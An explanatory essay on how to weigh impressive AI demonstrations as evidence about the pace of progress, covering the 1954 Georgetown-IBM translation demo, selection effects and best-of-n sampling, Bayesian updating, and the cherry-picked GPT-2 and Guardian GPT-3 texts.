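# How to Interpret Impressive AI Demonstrations as Evidence about the Speed of Technical Progress

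## What a demonstration can and cannot show

An AI demonstration is a public display of something a system did, such as a passage of text, a film of a robot, a working program, a proof, or a headline test score. Developers have announced advances this way since the 1950s, and governments, investors and forecasters have used these displays to judge how fast AI is improving. They have both overestimated and underestimated the pace. A demonstration shows that a system succeeded under conditions someone chose, but forecasting progress requires knowing how systems perform in general and how that performance changes from year to year.

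### The translation machine of 1954

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University invited scientists, officials and reporters to IBM's headquarters in New York to watch a computer translate Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian punched each sentence onto cards in Roman letters, and the machine, an IBM 701, produced a translation every six or seven seconds. IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), reports that the machine handled more than sixty sentences with a dictionary of 250 words and six rules. *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004) gives the same figures but counts word stems and endings among the 250 items, so the vocabulary was smaller than 250 words.

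Two Georgetown linguists, Léon Dostert and Paul Garvin, chose the sentences and designed the rules, which worked on numerical codes in the dictionary. The Russian stem *ugl-*, for example, belongs either to the word for coal or to the word for angle. Its code directed the program to check the ending that followed. The code for *-a* selected "angle", and the code for *-ya* selected "coal". Most of the sentences came from organic chemistry and followed a few patterns, such as "they obtain iron out of ore" and "they obtain gasoline out of crude oil". About twenty dealt with subjects such as law, politics and military affairs, and Hutchins concludes that the linguists had tailored the dictionary entries and codes for these sentences to the demonstration. None of the sentences contained a negative, a question or more than one clause.

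Dostert then predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence", electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages" might well be an accomplished fact. Later accounts often shorten this to a promise that translation would be solved by 1959, which is stronger than what he said. He also warned, as Kenny (1954) reported in the *Christian Science Monitor*, that nobody could yet put a Russian book in at one end and take an English book out at the other. The press release called the machine a "Kitty Hawk", after the site of the Wright brothers' first powered flight. But the caveats had little effect on how the story was told. In *Russian is turned into English by a fast electronic translator*, on the front page of the *New York Times*, Plumb (1954) gave the size of the vocabulary and immediately added that there were "no foreseeable limits" to the number of words the device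 could store.

Twelve years later, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences, reviewed the field for the agencies funding it. *Language and Machines* (1966), its report, put government spending on machine translation and closely related subjects at some $20 million over ten years. The committee found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and saw no immediate prospect of any. Georgetown's own project had tried to produce useful output in 1962, after eight years of work, but had needed human editors to repair it. The edited text took slightly longer to produce and cost more than ordinary human translation.

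ALPAC also printed some of the 1954 sentences beside recent output from four systems, and observed that the old ones were more readable. The recent samples were translations of a Russian article on space biology, in which a descendant of the Georgetown system translated the Russian term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". The committee called the early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins objects that the comparison was invalid, because Dostert had built a showcase to attract money and had never offered it as a prototype. He is right about the comparison, but his objection also makes the demonstration less informative. Observers took its fluency as a sign of what a larger system would do, but such idiomatic English depended on the small vocabulary and fixed patterns.

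### Whether, how often, how fast

Someone watching the 1954 translation demonstration might have wanted to know whether a computer could translate at all, how often it translated correctly, or how fast the field was moving. Each of these questions requires different evidence.

A single honest demonstration is direct evidence that a task can be done. Hutchins criticizes the publicity around the 1954 Georgetown-IBM demonstration of machine translation, but he accepts that the program ran and generated its translations by rule, and he notes that all earlier work in the field had been theoretical. The audience therefore learned something new, but only that a program could translate short declarative sentences of a few known patterns.

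A system's *reliability* is the share of attempts that succeed under stated conditions. By IBM's account the 701 translated every sentence smoothly, a success rate of 100 per cent. But the *denominator*, the set of attempts or problems from which the displayed successes come, was sixty-odd sentences that the system's designers had picked. A chemist would have cared about the sentences in a Soviet journal. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when the audience sees only what somebody chose from a larger set. Evidence on ordinary text came only in 1965, in a study that ALPAC cites. People who read physics papers in raw machine translation were 21 per cent slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower.

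The *level* of a technology is how capable its systems are at a given date, and the *rate* of progress is how fast that level changes. If a test gives level L₁ at time t₁ and level L₂ at time t₂, the average rate between them is (L₂ − L₁) / (t₂ − t₁). A single demonstration supplies at most one of these levels, so it cannot show the rate. The levels are also comparable only if they come from the same task under similar conditions. Comparing the sentences translated in 1954 with the space biology translated in the 1960s would wrongly suggest that machine translation had got worse, because the later text was harder.

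Dostert had no earlier machine to measure from, so he had to assume a rate of progress. He estimated that scientific and technical literature in general might need as many as a hundred rules, and the *New York Herald Tribune*, quoted by Hutchins, reported a matching vocabulary of 20,000 words. That is about seventeen times as many rules and eighty times as many words as the demonstration used. The estimate depends on the rules continuing to work as more are added. When money for a full project came in 1956, the Georgetown group studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it.

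A demonstration is evidence about the speed of progress when it can be compared with something earlier, either a result on the same task or a forecast of when AI would manage it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, usually a sceptic about AI timetables, wrote in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015) that photo-captioning programs were doing much better in 2014 than practitioners would have predicted five years before. The gap between the result and the expectation is evidence of speed, which the captions alone would not have provided.

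A demonstration that looks like a sudden advance may follow years of work that the public never saw. Brooks estimates in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that new research ideas need ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Adoption may be slow as well. Brooks (2018) observes in *My Dated Predictions* that people tend to underestimate how long it takes after a proof of concept. But technical progress can be fast while adoption is slow, so the speed of one is poor evidence about the speed of the other.

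### The forms a display takes

How much an outsider can learn depends heavily on who sets the conditions, and that varies with the form of the display.

With a chosen sample, such as a printed story or a picture, the developer controls nearly everything, including the request, the number of tries and what to publish. The number of tries matters more now than it did in 1954. The 701 followed fixed instructions, so the same cards gave the same English each time. A *generative model*, a program that learns from many examples to produce new text, images or sound, usually varies its output. A language model calculates probabilities for the next fragment of text, picks one partly by chance, adds it and repeats. Each pick influences the ones after it, so the same *prompt* (the instruction or text that a user supplies) can lead to a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next. A developer can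 therefore make many attempts and show only the best, a practice known as *best of n*.

People who film a demonstration have the same freedom over takes, and they can also cut the footage, change its playback speed and keep things out of the frame. A live demonstration can't be edited, but its organisers still control the task, the setting and the rehearsals, as they did at IBM.

Outsiders can inspect the quality of a finished product, such as a working program, a proof or a translated article, but they cannot easily see the labour behind it. In the 1960s the US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division issued English translations of Russian articles, which people called "machine-aided translation". ALPAC thought "human-aided machine translation" was more accurate, because the division relied on editors to correct the machine's errors.

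A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. The score covers a known number of tasks, which makes it much better evidence than a sample. The benchmark's designers choose the tasks and the rule, but whoever runs the test chooses the *elicitation*, meaning the prompts, tools and settings that bring out what a model can do. Much of this is set in the *harness*, the software that passes the model each task, manages its tools and memory, and limits its attempts. The same model can score quite differently in different harnesses. A model can also score well by recall if its training data contains test questions or answers, a problem called *contamination*.

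When the public can use a system, users choose the tasks, and they find failures that no developer would show. The developer still decides which version runs and what support it has, including human help. *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* reports that both large deployments of driverless cars in San Francisco had remote staff who helped the vehicles out of trouble every couple of minutes. Users are also selective about what they share, passing on the most impressive results and the worst mistakes but seldom the ordinary results.

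### Warnings against reading too much into a success

Dostert's extrapolation is an example of what the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, called the "first-step fallacy". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (2012), in *A History of First Step Fallacies*, applies the phrase to the AI research of the 1960s. He argues that for people who reason this way, the idea of a first step already includes a successful last one, and that they predict from limited early success that the whole project will succeed. He compares this to climbing a hill, which gives no assurance that a climber who keeps going will reach the sky, because there may be a serious obstacle ahead that nobody has noticed.

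The argument is against the hidden premise that the remaining steps resemble the one already taken. It does not show that the remaining steps will fail. Backpropagation is the learning method behind modern neural networks, but Brooks recounts that for much of the thirty years before its great successes, many researchers were sure it had no future. They were wrong, though he adds that it would have been no surprise if they had been right. Evidence about the next steps would help a forecaster, above all evidence on whether performance holds up as the developers widen the task.

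In a 2017 essay for MIT Technology Review, *The seven deadly sins of AI predictions*, Brooks warns against inferring competence from performance on a particular task. By competence he means the wider ability we would expect of a person who did that task. If a stranger tells us that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we can safely assume that they also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether a three-month-old baby can play, because people who have the first ability generally have the others. The image-labelling programs of the time could produce the caption but could not answer those questions. Similarly, in an example Brooks gave in 2015, chess programs beat every human player but could not explain to a pupil why one move was better than another.

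Models that accept both pictures and text now easily answer questions like those in Brooks's Frisbee example. Brooks was right that the caption did not prove the wider ability, but it also did not show how soon that ability would come. In his later post on the three laws, he goes further and states that language models "cannot reason at all". That claim about the technology's limits needs its own evidence. The distinction between performance and competence cannot supply it, because one success is a poor guide both to what else a system can do and to what it cannot do.

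### Underclaiming

The opposite mistake, underclaiming, has received much less attention. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Samuel Bowman (2021) defines it as making scholarly claims that imply the best current systems are much less capable than they are. Bowman, a researcher in natural language processing, found the habit among his own colleagues, often as a well-meant reaction to hype.

His main example begins with a sound result. In 2017 Robin Jia and Percy Liang took SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages, and automatically altered the examples in a way that fooled models but not people. The best system they studied scored 81 out of 100 on the original questions and 39 on the harder of two altered sets. By 2019 a newer model, XLNet-Base, scored 89 and 69. Its shortfall on the altered set was 31 points, down from 61, so the error had roughly halved in two years. Estimating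 the rate of progress requires two scores on the same test, which are available in this case. Yet papers from 2020 still cited the 2017 failure as a fact about "current deep learning systems".

Part of the cause is that published analysis lags behind the newest models. Bowman drew a random sample of ten papers on pretrained language models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None examined a model newer than summer 2019, and five examined only BERT, which Google had released in autumn 2018. The median gap between a model's release and the analysis of its weaknesses was nearly three years (a similar count at a later conference gave two). Anyone who surveys this literature is comparing the newest systems' successes with older systems' failures, and may decide that the successes cannot be real. But a model could perform far better than its predecessor. On one test of common-sense reasoning,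 BERT did slightly worse than chance, and its successor DeBERTa reached 96 per cent.

Failures can be selected too. Some researchers build a test by asking people to write questions until a particular model gets them wrong, and then keep only those questions. This is the reverse of Dostert's choice of sentences. Any model that ever makes mistakes would score zero on a test built against it in this way, and similar models will also do badly. Such a test can be useful for finding weaknesses, but Bowman considers the absolute score meaningless as a measure of ability.

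He thinks hype is at least as serious a problem, and calls a prominent 2018 paper's claim of human parity in machine translation a severe overstatement. He proposes that anyone who reports a failure should say what kind of model failed, whether it is significantly weaker than the best available, and whether somebody designed the test to trick it or a model like it. He deliberately applies this rule only to failures, because developers try to reproduce old successes in the next generation of models and eliminate old failures, so a reported failure tends to go out of date sooner. This argument depends on continuity between generations, which the 1954 translator did not have. Its successors dropped its coding, attempted harder text, and lost its fluency.

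## How much one demonstration should move a forecast

People who overclaim move their forecasts too far after a display, and people who underclaim don't move them far enough. Bayes' rule, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, gives the right distance. It needs at least two rival hypotheses, which here are that AI is progressing fast and that it is progressing slowly. In its odds form the rule is

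new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. A forecaster might think fast and slow progress equally likely, and judge that a demonstration this good would have appeared by now with probability 0.9 under fast progress and 0.6 under slow progress. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1.5 to 1, so the probability of fast progress rises from 50 to 60 per cent. A forecaster who started at 20 per cent would end at about 27 per cent.

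Impressiveness is not a separate factor in this calculation. A demonstration with a 2 per cent chance of appearing under fast progress and a 1 per cent chance under slow progress would astonish most people, yet its likelihood ratio is only 2. The probability under slow progress is easier to forget. When the IBM 701 produced fluent English in 1954, the audience saw what they would have expected if machine translation were nearly solved. But a program built around hand-picked sentences could have produced the same English in a field that was about to stall, so the ratio was close to 1.

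Likelihood ratios multiply when the evidence is independent. Three unrelated demonstrations with a ratio of 1.5 each have a combined ratio of about 3.4, which raises a probability of 50 per cent to 77 per cent. Multiplying the ratios for three films of the same robot would overstate the evidence, because anyone who has seen the first film should expect the others whether progress is fast or slow.

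### The number of attempts

If a system succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails all n attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ and has at least one success to show with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table compares a system that succeeds 20 per cent of the time with one that succeeds 5 per cent of the time, when the audience sees one success and nothing else. The last column applies to a viewer who initially thought the two systems equally likely.

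| Attempts | Chance of a success to show, 20% system | Chance of a success to show, 5% system | Likelihood ratio | Probability that it is the 20% system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 4.0 | 80% |
| 10 | 89% | 40% | 2.2 | 69% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 92% | 1.08 | 52% |

After fifty attempts, even the weak system will usually have produced something worth filming. A viewer who knows n can use the right row, and developers sometimes disclose it, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it printed the number of tries beside samples from its language model GPT-2. If a viewer doesn't know n and beforehand considered one attempt and fifty attempts equally likely, the ratio is about 1.2. This is far below the midpoint of 4.0 and 1.08 because a success is itself evidence that there were many attempts.

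The number of successes also matters, so the same film can be evidence for either system, depending on what the developer discloses about the other nine attempts. If exactly two of the ten attempts worked, the likelihood ratio is back to about 4. If exactly one did, the ratio is 0.85, which slightly favours the weaker system.

These ratios concern the capability of one system, and a demonstration is even weaker evidence about the rate of progress. Suppose the better system would exist by now with probability 0.7 if progress is fast and 0.4 if it is slow, and that otherwise only the weaker one would exist. A success on a single attempt is 4 times as likely with the better system as with the weaker one, but only 1.4 times as likely if progress is fast as if it is slow. This second ratio falls to about 1.25 for the best of ten attempts and 1.02 for the best of fifty.

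Presenters also select across tasks, and the press selects across laboratories. If results are normally distributed, the best of 10 independent results will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 100 about 2.5. The best result in a field that grows from 10 laboratories to 100 would therefore be about one standard deviation higher even if the typical system had not improved. Some of that increase is real, since one laboratory may have built a better system than the rest, and a forecaster may care only about the best system. The part that comes from lucky runs reflects only the larger number of runs.

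### Evidence that someone has chosen

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) illustrates the general point with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, with both equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three flips whatever they showed, each head doubles the odds that the coin is biased towards heads, bringing them to 8 to 1. If the speaker reports every head and no tails, the other seven flips must have been tails, and the odds are 1 to 16. The listener has to update on the fact that a speaker following a certain rule made this report, which is different evidence from the flips.

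Yudkowsky also warns against supposing that unheard counterarguments exist as an excuse to ignore unwelcome evidence. Someone who already knows a dispute well has usually heard the best arguments for their own side, so a one-sided case from the other camp gives them no reason to imagine more. Similarly, a sceptic who has followed an AI system's failures for years can't dismiss a new success by supposing that there must be more failures somewhere. People new to the subject who have heard only the developer's account have better grounds for caution.

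Economists have studied what happens when the person choosing the evidence wants to persuade and the audience knows it. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) introduces the problem with a firm that offers shares to investors and gives them "an impressive demonstration of its new technology". The basic model comes from *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981), in which a salesman has several pieces of data about a product and may report or conceal each of them but cannot falsify any. If communication costs nothing and the buyer can detect any withholding, the buyer does best to assume that anything withheld is very unfavourable, and the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. Sanford Grossman also published a similar argument in 1981.

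Economists call this process unravelling, and it works from the top down. For example, five developers might have systems that are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent reliable, and each could publish its figure. If all stay silent, the public assumes that each system has the average reliability, 50 per cent. The developers at 70 and 90 therefore gain by publishing. The average of those still silent is now 30, so the developer at 50 publishes too. That lowers the average to 20, so the developer at 30 publishes. Only the developer at 10 is still silent, and the public can infer from its silence that its system is the least reliable.

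Real AI demonstrations rarely come with a success rate, and Milgrom's conditions help to explain why. A viewer usually can't tell whether a developer is hiding a figure or never measured one. If half of all developers never measured theirs, and their systems are no better or worse than the rest, the public has to average them in with the concealers, and it estimates a silent developer's success rate at about 41 per cent. Developers at 50 per cent and above still publish, but those at 10 and 30 can now hide among the ones with nothing to report. Under these assumptions, silence slightly lowers the public's estimate of a system's reliability, and learning that a developer has published a figure raises it even before anyone reads the number.

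Unravelling also requires a sceptical audience. In the experiment in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, some participants played researchers, who could manipulate the choice of a sample, and others played evaluators, who decided whether to approve the result. The researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators deviated significantly.

### When the best result is a good guide

Selection doesn't always destroy information. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, compare an evaluator who sees a random result with one who sees the highest of k results. For example, an examiner might pick questions at random or let the candidate choose favourites from a larger batch. They find that which result is more informative depends on how chance variation is distributed, especially in the upper tail.

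If results follow a normal distribution, the evaluator learns more from the best of k than from a single result. The best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations too high, but an evaluator who knows it was the best of ten can subtract that. The corrected measurement is steadier than a single result because the best of ten varies from batch to batch by only about 0.6 of a single result's standard deviation. If results follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, the best of ten varies about 1.2 times as much as a single result, and the evaluator learns less. The Gumbel distribution is the boundary between these cases, because taking the maximum shifts the results upward and changes nothing else. A system whose outputs are all of similar quality would be closer to the normal case, while one that mostly produces rubbish and occasionally something brilliant would have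 a long upper tail, and its best output would be a poor guide to the rest.

A good demonstration can also rationally lower a viewer's opinion of a system, if the viewer knows how the demonstration was selected. The best of ten attempts should beat the average by about 1.5 standard deviations, so if it beats the viewer's estimate of that average by only one, the estimate was probably too high. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away*, a note on Gwern.net, makes this argument about debates. If an advocate who could have picked the strongest case presents a weak one, that counts against the advocate's side.

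This is consistent with the table, in which more attempts always made a success less informative, because the table leaves out failures. A viewer who learns whether any attempt succeeded, and must guess which of the two systems made the attempts, would be right 57.5 per cent of the time after one attempt, 75 per cent after ten and 54 per cent after fifty. Ten attempts are the most useful of the three because the weaker system often fails all ten, and complete failure is strong evidence that the system is the weaker one. An audience that sees only successes can get this evidence only by noticing that an expected demonstration has not appeared.

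The favourable result for normal variation also depends on knowing how many results the presenter chose from. A viewer who can't tell whether a display is the best of 10 or the best of 100 doesn't know whether to subtract 1.5 standard deviations or 2.5, and that uncertainty can outweigh the gain in steadiness. Di Tillio and colleagues find that selection harms viewers even with normal variation if they see only results that clear a fixed bar. They also show that cheaper sampling gives the presenter a reason to collect more results before choosing, so viewers should expect each display to be chosen from more results as the cost of running a model falls.

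### Expecting to be impressed

The forecaster in the first example gave the display a probability of 0.9 under fast progress and 0.6 under slow progress, so at even odds its overall probability was 0.75. If the display fails to appear, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.4, or one to four, and the probability of fast progress falls to 20 per cent. The average of the two outcomes is 0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 20 = 50, exactly where the forecaster began. This always holds:

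P(fast) = P(fast | display) × P(display) + P(fast | no display) × P(no display)

This principle is called conservation of expected evidence, or the law of total expectation, as the LessWrong forum's entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* notes. If a demonstration will probably raise a forecast slightly, there must be a small chance that it will lower the forecast a lot. Anyone who would treat a successful launch as a sign of fast progress must therefore treat a missing or disappointing one as a sign of slow progress, and must adjust their forecast by more in that case if they expected success.

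In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses people who become more worried each time a better model comes out. His subject is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, but the reasoning holds for any forecast. In his example, someone is 80 per cent sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". They would put the risk at 50 per cent if it is and at 10 per cent if it isn't. Their estimate today should therefore be 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 per cent. If they say 10 per cent today but expect to raise the figure later, their beliefs are inconsistent.

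The same check works for the speed of progress. Consider a forecaster who gives fast progress a 30 per cent chance, thinks next year's models are 80 per cent likely to be impressive, and would raise the estimate to 60 per cent if they are. Even if disappointing models would lower the estimate to zero, today's estimate should already be at least 0.8 × 60 = 48 per cent. Either the current estimate is too low or the planned reaction is too strong.

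Carlsmith derives a general limit from the same principle. Nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their probability for something will later be x times as high. Someone at 5 per cent should give at most even odds to ever reaching 10. A reader's comment under the essay extends this to estimates that swing back and forth. A forecaster at 20 per cent should give at most a two-thirds chance to reaching 30, and at most a seven-eighths chance to then falling back to 20. They should therefore give less than half a per cent to going through that cycle ten times. People whose estimates jump at every product launch and sink back before the next one are probably reacting to the launches with little regard for what they had expected.

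The direction of a change can still be predictable. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a boat is on a river with an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign saying so a mile downstream. The passengers have an 80 per cent chance of finding no sign, in which case their estimate will rise to 10 per cent. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks AI might stall next year, but probably won't, can expect to raise their estimate of fast progress when it doesn't. The rise should be modest, because they already thought a stall was unlikely. Another commenter cites work on interest rates by the macroeconomists Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson, and argues that even sound updating can look predictable when the quantity being forecast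 drifts slowly. A run of upward revisions is therefore a reason to check the earlier forecasts, but not proof that they were irrational.

### Whether seeing it should make a difference

A defender of the late reaction could reply that the forecaster wrote down the earlier number without imagining what it meant, and could only do so after seeing the demonstration. Carlsmith has a good deal of sympathy with this. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but part of him was still surprised when he first used the models of 2023. In general, he trusts his up-close judgement more on matters that are hard to picture, as a soldier at the front may understand a casualty figure better than the journalist who reports it accurately.

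But his own examples suggest that a demonstration often adds little. In 2021 he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent, and the chance of the relevant kind of advanced AI at 65 per cent. Together these implied a risk of about 8 per cent if such systems arrived. Just by imagining himself facing one, he realised that he would be far more worried than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate. On another occasion he read a paper in which 25 artificial characters in a simulated town organised a Valentine's Day party, and he felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation. He counts that shift as a mistake, because a friend had told him months earlier that such simulated agents were coming and he had not doubted it.

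The reply therefore justifies correcting a bad number, but it doesn't make the demonstration strong evidence. The forecaster who moved from 30 to 60 per cent should have been at 48 or above beforehand, so the demonstration accounts for at most 12 of the 30 points, and the rest corrected an earlier mistake. Other forecasts made in the same detached way probably need the same correction, and next year's launch should not produce another jump of 30 points.

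Vividness can also mislead. Carlsmith gives the example of people with a flying phobia, who know that their estimate of the chance of a crash will rise sharply once they board. They should not raise it in advance, because their fear is just as strong on flights that land safely and so has a likelihood ratio of 1. Carlsmith expects charming human avatars to have a similar effect on people's beliefs about whether AI systems are conscious.

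A forecaster can separate the two cases by writing down, before a release, what the system will probably do and how the forecast should change if it does more or less. *Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a follow-up to Carlsmith's essay, does this for about a year ahead. If the system performs as predicted and the forecaster is still shaken, the surprise can't have come from the system's abilities. The forecaster should then ask whether the old probability was careless or the new feeling is unreliable. If the probability was careless, Carlsmith recommends saying "oops" and moving to the better number at once, rather than holding on to the old one out of loyalty.

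### When a result says something about speed

A forecast with a stated range shows which results deserve a large response. For example, if the best system scores 50 on a fixed test today, a forecaster might expect the top score to rise 10 points in the next year, with a standard deviation of 4 for uncertainty about the rate of progress. They allow another 4 for accidents that affect a single year's score, such as whether a new model comes out just before or just after the deadline. The forecast is then 60, with a standard deviation of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7, so the score should fall between about 51 and 69 nine times in ten.

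The two sources of uncertainty are equally large, so with normal distributions Bayes' rule assigns half of any surprise to the rate:

new estimate of the yearly gain = 10 + ½ × (score − 60)

If the score is 60, the estimate stays at 10 points a year. The new record beats the old one by ten points and may well make headlines, but the forecaster expected it. Their uncertainty about the rate falls from 4 to 2.8, but they have no reason to think progress is faster than they had estimated. A score of 62 moves the estimate to 11. A score of 72, well outside the range, moves it to 16, and a score of 54 lowers it to 7 even though it is also a record.

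A surprise should move the estimate less when the forecaster knows less about the test conditions. If accidents had a standard deviation of 8 instead of 4, as they might for a headline score that a developer obtained with its own prompts and tools, the forecaster should attribute only a fifth of the surprise to the rate. The score of 72 would then raise the estimate from 10 to 12.4. If the score was the best of several runs, the forecaster should also subtract the expected gain from picking the best run before comparing the score with the forecast. The formula also doesn't account for contamination or a change of harness, which become more plausible the further a result lies outside the range. A forecaster who sees 72 can reasonably wait for someone to repeat the test under the old conditions before raising the estimate all the way to 16.

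## Language models: the GPT-2 and GPT-3 samples

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on text from eight million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) included eight passages written by the model and stated how many tries each one took. The most famous continues a short, human-written report that a scientist has found English-speaking unicorns in a valley in the Andes. GPT-2 added nine paragraphs in the style of a news story, quoting an invented biologist named Jorge Pérez. OpenAI labelled the passage "machine-written, 10 tries".

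### Seventy tries for eight samples

Readers can use the labels to work out the success rates in the table's last column. Each is the rate per try at which the listed number of independent tries has a 50% chance of producing at least one text this good.

| Subject of the prompt | Tries | Success rate that gives an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen nuclear material; GPT-2 itself; Legolas and Gimli | 1 each | 50% |
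| Miley Cyrus shoplifting | 2 | 29% |
| Causes of the US Civil War | 5 | 13% |
| Unicorns in the Andes | 10 | 6.7% |
| John F. Kennedy returning as a robot; the case against recycling | 25 each | 2.7% |

The unicorn story would therefore be no great surprise even if the model wrote something that good only once in fifteen tries. The same goes for the Kennedy speech at a rate of one in 37. The eight samples took 70 tries, or about nine per sample. If OpenAI's staff stopped at the first good text each time, this suggests a success rate of roughly 11 per cent on these prompts. If they generated a batch and picked the best, as the round numbers of tries (5, 10 and 25) suggest, the rate could be higher, because the rejected texts may have included other good ones.

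OpenAI also estimated that GPT-2 gave reasonable samples "about 50% of the time" on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus and *The Lord of the Rings*. A model that succeeds half the time needs two tries on average. The Miley Cyrus sample took two tries and the Tolkien sample took one, which is consistent with the estimate, but two samples are a weak check.

OpenAI's staff also chose the eight samples by hand. They acknowledged in a footnote that they were "thus engaging in some meta-cherry-picking", although they believed the samples were "not too unrepresentative". This selection matters most for the three samples labelled as first tries, which look like the strongest evidence on the page. If only one try in ten gave a printable text, and the staff tried thirty prompts once each, they would still expect three successes on the first try. OpenAI did not report how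 many prompts the staff tried, only the number of tries per prompt.

Some of the samples also contain contradictions. The unicorns in the story have four horns each, and in the Tolkien passage Gimli is in the thick of a battle but hasn't taken part in it. The unicorn story was the best of ten tries, so the other nine were probably no more coherent. OpenAI itself listed such failures, including fires that burned under water.

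At first, outsiders could not check how good GPT-2's output usually was, because OpenAI withheld the full model for fear of misuse. In May 2019, OpenAI released about 250,000 outputs for each combination of model size and sampling setting it covered. Anyone could then read outputs chosen at random, which gave a far better idea of ordinary output than the eight samples had.

### An essay cut from eight

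In September 2020 the *Guardian* published an opinion article headlined "A robot wrote this entire article. Are you scared yet, human?" It was supposedly written by GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced that May and which was more than a hundred times larger than its predecessor, GPT-2. The editors asked for about 500 words on why humans have nothing to fear from AI, and supplied an introduction for the model to continue. Liam Porr, a computer science student at Berkeley, used the model to generate eight essays. The commissioning editor, Amana Fontanella-Khan, then combined the "most thought-provoking" parts into one, according to *Guardian opinion editor was 'blown away' by AI-written comment piece* (Tobitt, 2020).

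The published article was a little over 1,100 words long, according to TechTalks (2020). If the eight essays were close to the requested length, the editors had about 4,000 words to choose from and printed just over a quarter of them. They disclosed the eight runs and the editing in a note below the article, but did not print the essays themselves with it. Readers shared the article more than 46,000 times.

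Fontanella-Khan told Tobitt that the outputs varied greatly in tone, from cheeky to earnest, and that she wanted readers to see the range. One essay would not have shown it, and printing all eight "would have seemed like just too much". She argued that the newspaper treats human contributors the same way, and the newspaper claimed in its note that this piece took less time to edit than many human ones. She considered the piece representative of "what the best outputs of GPT-3 can be".

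Critics objected that nobody could tell how much of the quality came from the editors. The Next Web's *The Guardian’s GPT-3-generated article is everything wrong with AI media hype* (2020) quotes the science writer Martin Robbins, who compared the method to pasting together lines from spam emails and claiming that the spammers wrote *Hamlet*. Daniel Leufer, a fellow at Mozilla, would have been interested to see the eight essays themselves. Charlie Beckett, who directed a journalism and AI project at the London School of Economics, told Tobitt much the same, though he thought the article was reasonable journalism. Within days the *Guardian* ran a reply by Albert Fox Cahn. In *California Magazine*, Laura Smith quotes him as calling GPT-3 "quite impressive" but useless without human inputs and edits.

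The critics had the stronger argument, because joining the best parts of eight essays selects for quality much more strongly than choosing the best essay. Suppose each essay consists of nine passages whose quality varies independently. The best of eight passages is on average 1.4 standard deviations better than a typical one, and an editor who chooses each passage separately gets that gain throughout the article. A whole essay's quality is the average of its nine passages, so it varies only a third as much, and choosing the best essay gains only about 0.5 of those standard deviations. Real passages are less independent and less interchangeable than this, but the direction of the effect is clear.

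Even after editing, the article clearly shows that GPT-3 could write fluent sentences and paragraphs. But splicing also hides whether it could sustain an argument for a page, which is the most interesting question and one that only an uncut essay could answer. The comparison with human contributors fails here, because an editor who cuts a columnist's draft already knows that the columnist can write a complete one.

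### Chosen failures

Most people who tried GPT-3 in its first months published no statistics. A forum discussion, *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?*, points out that selection began before users posted anything, because they could undo a dull reply and try again, or trim the end of a rambling one.

One commenter in the discussion adds that critics enjoyed sharing bad samples even more than other people enjoyed sharing good ones. The commenter estimates that picking good samples can make a model that succeeds once in a hundred tries look perfect, while bad prompts and settings can make a model that nearly always succeeds look hopeless. The figures are only illustrative, but the mechanism is real. GPT-3 continued text rather than trying to answer questions correctly, and much of the text it had learned from contained mistakes. nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint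 you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, argues that the model's task therefore included predicting and reproducing a given writer's errors. A carelessly worded question could prompt a wrong answer by resembling the start of a document that contained one.

The writer Gwern Branwen, who published a large collection of GPT-3's output in 2020, concluded that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. A right answer that a model could hardly have reached by luck shows that it has the ability in some form, while a wrong answer may be the fault of the prompt. The blog post *GPT-3* (July 2020) states in nearly the same terms that sampling cannot prove absence, and illustrates this by running four slightly different openings for a story five times each.

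The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, so guessing scores 50 per cent. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 reported a result no better than guessing, and the model appeared unable to do the task. Other users later got above 70 per cent from the same model by changing the prompt, and nost cites the test as one where the paper's prompt wording was severely suboptimal.

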